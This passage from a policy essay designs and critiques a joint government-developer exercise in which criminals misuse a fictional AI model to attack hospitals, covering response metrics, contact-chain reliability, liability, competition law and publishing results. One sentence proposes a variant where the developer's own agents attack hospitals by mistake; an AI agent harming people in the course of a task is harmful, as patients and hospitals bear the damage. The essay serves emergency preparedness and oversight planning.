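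Players can use only the powers their governments have at the time of the exercise. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is right, the British officials would have to ask Corvane for help. The Americans might look for a power they could adapt, but would have to explain how it applied to criminals who already had accounts. Corvane's chief executive is free to refuse. A refusal would still be useful, because one of the main reasons to hold the exercise is to find out on what grounds a developer would refuse and what officials could do next.

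An evaluator with a synchronised clock sits with each organisation. The evaluators record when somebody first suspects Larch, when a person with authority at Corvane hears about it, and when each decision is made and takes effect. They also count the planted accounts found, the innocent accounts closed and the minutes each hospital spends without a working system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar measures for AI exercises, including the time taken to assess a report and how long an attacker remains active. It also proposes measuring the quality of disclosure. Evaluators could score that here by checking whether the rival developer can find the attackers using only the warning it received.

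Controllers note every prompt players receive. If players remember to send the warning only when the rival's message arrives at eight hours, they have failed that task, even if they then send it within five minutes.

The two governments and Corvane should agree beforehand on what counts as a serious failure. Examples could include taking more than an hour to reach anyone with authority, cutting off a hospital that has no fallback, acting on the forged email, or restoring a model that testers have just broken. Missing a target by ten minutes is less serious. The exercise as a whole fails if evaluators can't reconstruct who decided what and when, because nobody will know what to fix.

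This scenario is easier than a real attack in that the investigator links the ransomware to Larch almost immediately, whereas real victims might take weeks to find the link, or never find it. The scenario also covers only one of the eight combinations for cyberattacks. Organisers could next run a version without criminals, in which Corvane's own agents attack the hospitals by mistake. Closing accounts would then be useless, and Corvane would have more reason to delay telling anyone.

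### How a contact chain fails

The first hours of the Larch exercise depend on five hand-offs. The hospital has to reach the British cyber agency, which has to reach Corvane's duty contact. The duty contact has to find an engineer who can search the logs, and the engineer has to find an executive who can approve a restriction. Corvane also has to reach the cloud company that resells access to the model.

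Suppose each hand-off works 90% of the time and failures are independent. The chance that the whole chain works is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So a chain of fairly reliable people fails about two times in five. Now give each step a backup contact who also answers 90% of the time, independently of the first. Both fail only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so each step works 99% of the time, and the chance for the chain becomes

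0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

No single organisation can achieve this. If Corvane added backups only for the two steps inside the company, the chain would still work only 71% of the time. Removing two hand-offs, for example by giving the duty contact the power to restrict the model, would raise the success rate to 73% without any backups. This would help, but it means trusting a duty manager with a decision that could affect millions of customers.

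Backup contacts are often less independent than they look. A deputy may be on the same flight as the manager, or use the same telephone network. The table shows what happens as the backup becomes more likely to fail when the first contact does.

| Chance that the backup fails when the first contact has failed | Chance that each step works | Chance that the chain works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 99% | 95% |
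| 30% | 97% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 90% | 59% |

In the last row, the backups add nothing. A shared failure can also affect every step at once. If all the contacts rely on one messaging service that is down 5% of the time, the 95% falls to about 90%. A second contact is therefore much more useful if they live somewhere else and can be reached on a different network.

Using backup contacts also takes time. If everyone waits 15 minutes for the first contact before trying the second, the total delay over the five steps averages only 7.5 minutes but could reach 75 minutes. Calling both people at once avoids the wait but wakes more people.

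The 90% figure is an assumption, and regular unannounced calls would provide a measured one. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 capabilities with no substitutes. By the same arithmetic, if each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time.

### Obstacles

Developers will worry about exposing trade secrets. A log search might reveal how long a company keeps records, and a restriction might reveal how its safeguards work. Using invented customers and a test copy reduces this risk, and rival companies can leave the call while one developer's engineers explain their systems. Evaluators need to know how long the search took and what it found, but rarely how the software did it. Some exposure will remain, particularly if government testers try to break the safeguards.

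Exercises can partly avoid the problem of classification. Mengesha and colleagues argue that allies can easily share a library of scenarios because it contains threat models, not intelligence. The Larch exercise needs no classified information. But a real warning might come from a spy, so some exercises should include a classified message and measure how long officials take to produce a version that Corvane's engineers are allowed to read. Cyber Storm exercises have had trouble with this step for almost two decades.

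Liability is a harder problem, because once a drill has shown that a company can't find criminals in its logs, the company can no longer claim it didn't know. A victim's lawyer or a regulator could use the after-action report against it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would partly protect companies by exempting non-public information they submit from freedom of information laws and by forgiving minor violations corrected within 30 days. But the exemption does not mention private lawsuits, and a badly failed drill may not count as minor. A fairer rule might stop anyone from penalising a company for a fault found in a drill if the company fixes it by an agreed date. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then leave the fault unfixed.

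Competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves. President Trump's accord with AI companies encourages them to "meet regularly" to set safety standards, which Nguyen regards as an important concession. A couple of weeks earlier, Trump had spoken of watching the industry through the Justice Department. A president's encouragement is not a legal exemption. Exchanging duty phone numbers and technical signs of an attack should be fairly safe, especially with officials and lawyers present. An agreement among several developers to withdraw their models together would be riskier, since it could look like rivals restricting supply. In an exercise, each company should decide separately whether to withdraw its model, and somebody should keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion.

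Small developers may not be able to spare staff for exercises. The Larch exercise would take up to about 12 hours from each of 40 players, or roughly 480 hours in total, not counting preparation. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would initially cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and officials would have to consider the burden on small businesses when updating the definition of a covered company. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that government teams try to compromise frontier developers' systems, after first building trust with the companies. Under its plan, participation could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

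Small developers should take part in at least some exercises, because attackers can choose the least prepared company. A small company can practise answering a telephone call and closing a test account in an afternoon, and a government could lend it evaluators for larger exercises.

Some people will also reasonably fear that officials who have practised withdrawing a model will do it too readily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models through export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes an August letter in which five senators asked the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer would have 48 hours to ask for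 an order to be reconsidered. Officials would then have five days to answer, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If they didn't answer, the request would fail.

The June case also shows that officials can restrict a model without a published rehearsal, so avoiding exercises would not prevent them from using that power. A well-designed exercise could make them more careful, by showing them a hospital losing a tool it needs or attackers moving to another model within hours. But if every scenario ends with a shutdown, players will come to see shutdown as success, so organisers should include emergencies in which the right decision is to leave the model running, and score an unnecessary withdrawal as a failure.

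### Publishing the results

Publishing exercise results would let other companies learn from a failure without repeating it, and would put pressure on everyone to complete their corrective actions. It would also help researchers, who currently have almost no data on times or success rates for joint exercises. If a government keeps every result secret, outsiders can't check its claim that an exercise succeeded.

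The reasons for secrecy in Cy-Phy 23 weigh against this: published weaknesses can help attackers, and companies that expect to be named may stay away. Those that do take part may insist on easier scenarios, and evaluators might soften their findings if they knew a company's share price depended on them.

Mengesha and colleagues consider a similar objection to publishing gaps in governments' capabilities. They reply that their scenarios come from published sources and that an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This is convincing for general weaknesses, such as the British government's lack of power to restrict a model, but much less so for details an attacker might never discover alone, such as a telephone that nobody answers or a safeguard that fails against one particular method.

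Leaving companies' names out of the report would not protect them very well, because there are so few frontier developers. If four take part and the report shows that one took nine hours to search its logs, journalists will soon ask all four about it. Combining results from several exercises would help, but with one large exercise a year, collecting enough results could take years.

Delayed publication would probably work better. Organisers could publish each task's pass criterion, the time taken and whether the players passed, say 90 days after the exercise, while withholding telephone numbers, technical methods and the details of any fault that attackers could still use. They should set the publication date before the exercise and keep to it even if the corrective actions are unfinished. A company would then have three months to fix a problem such as an unanswered emergency line before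 anyone read about it, and the fixed date would give it a reason to finish on time.
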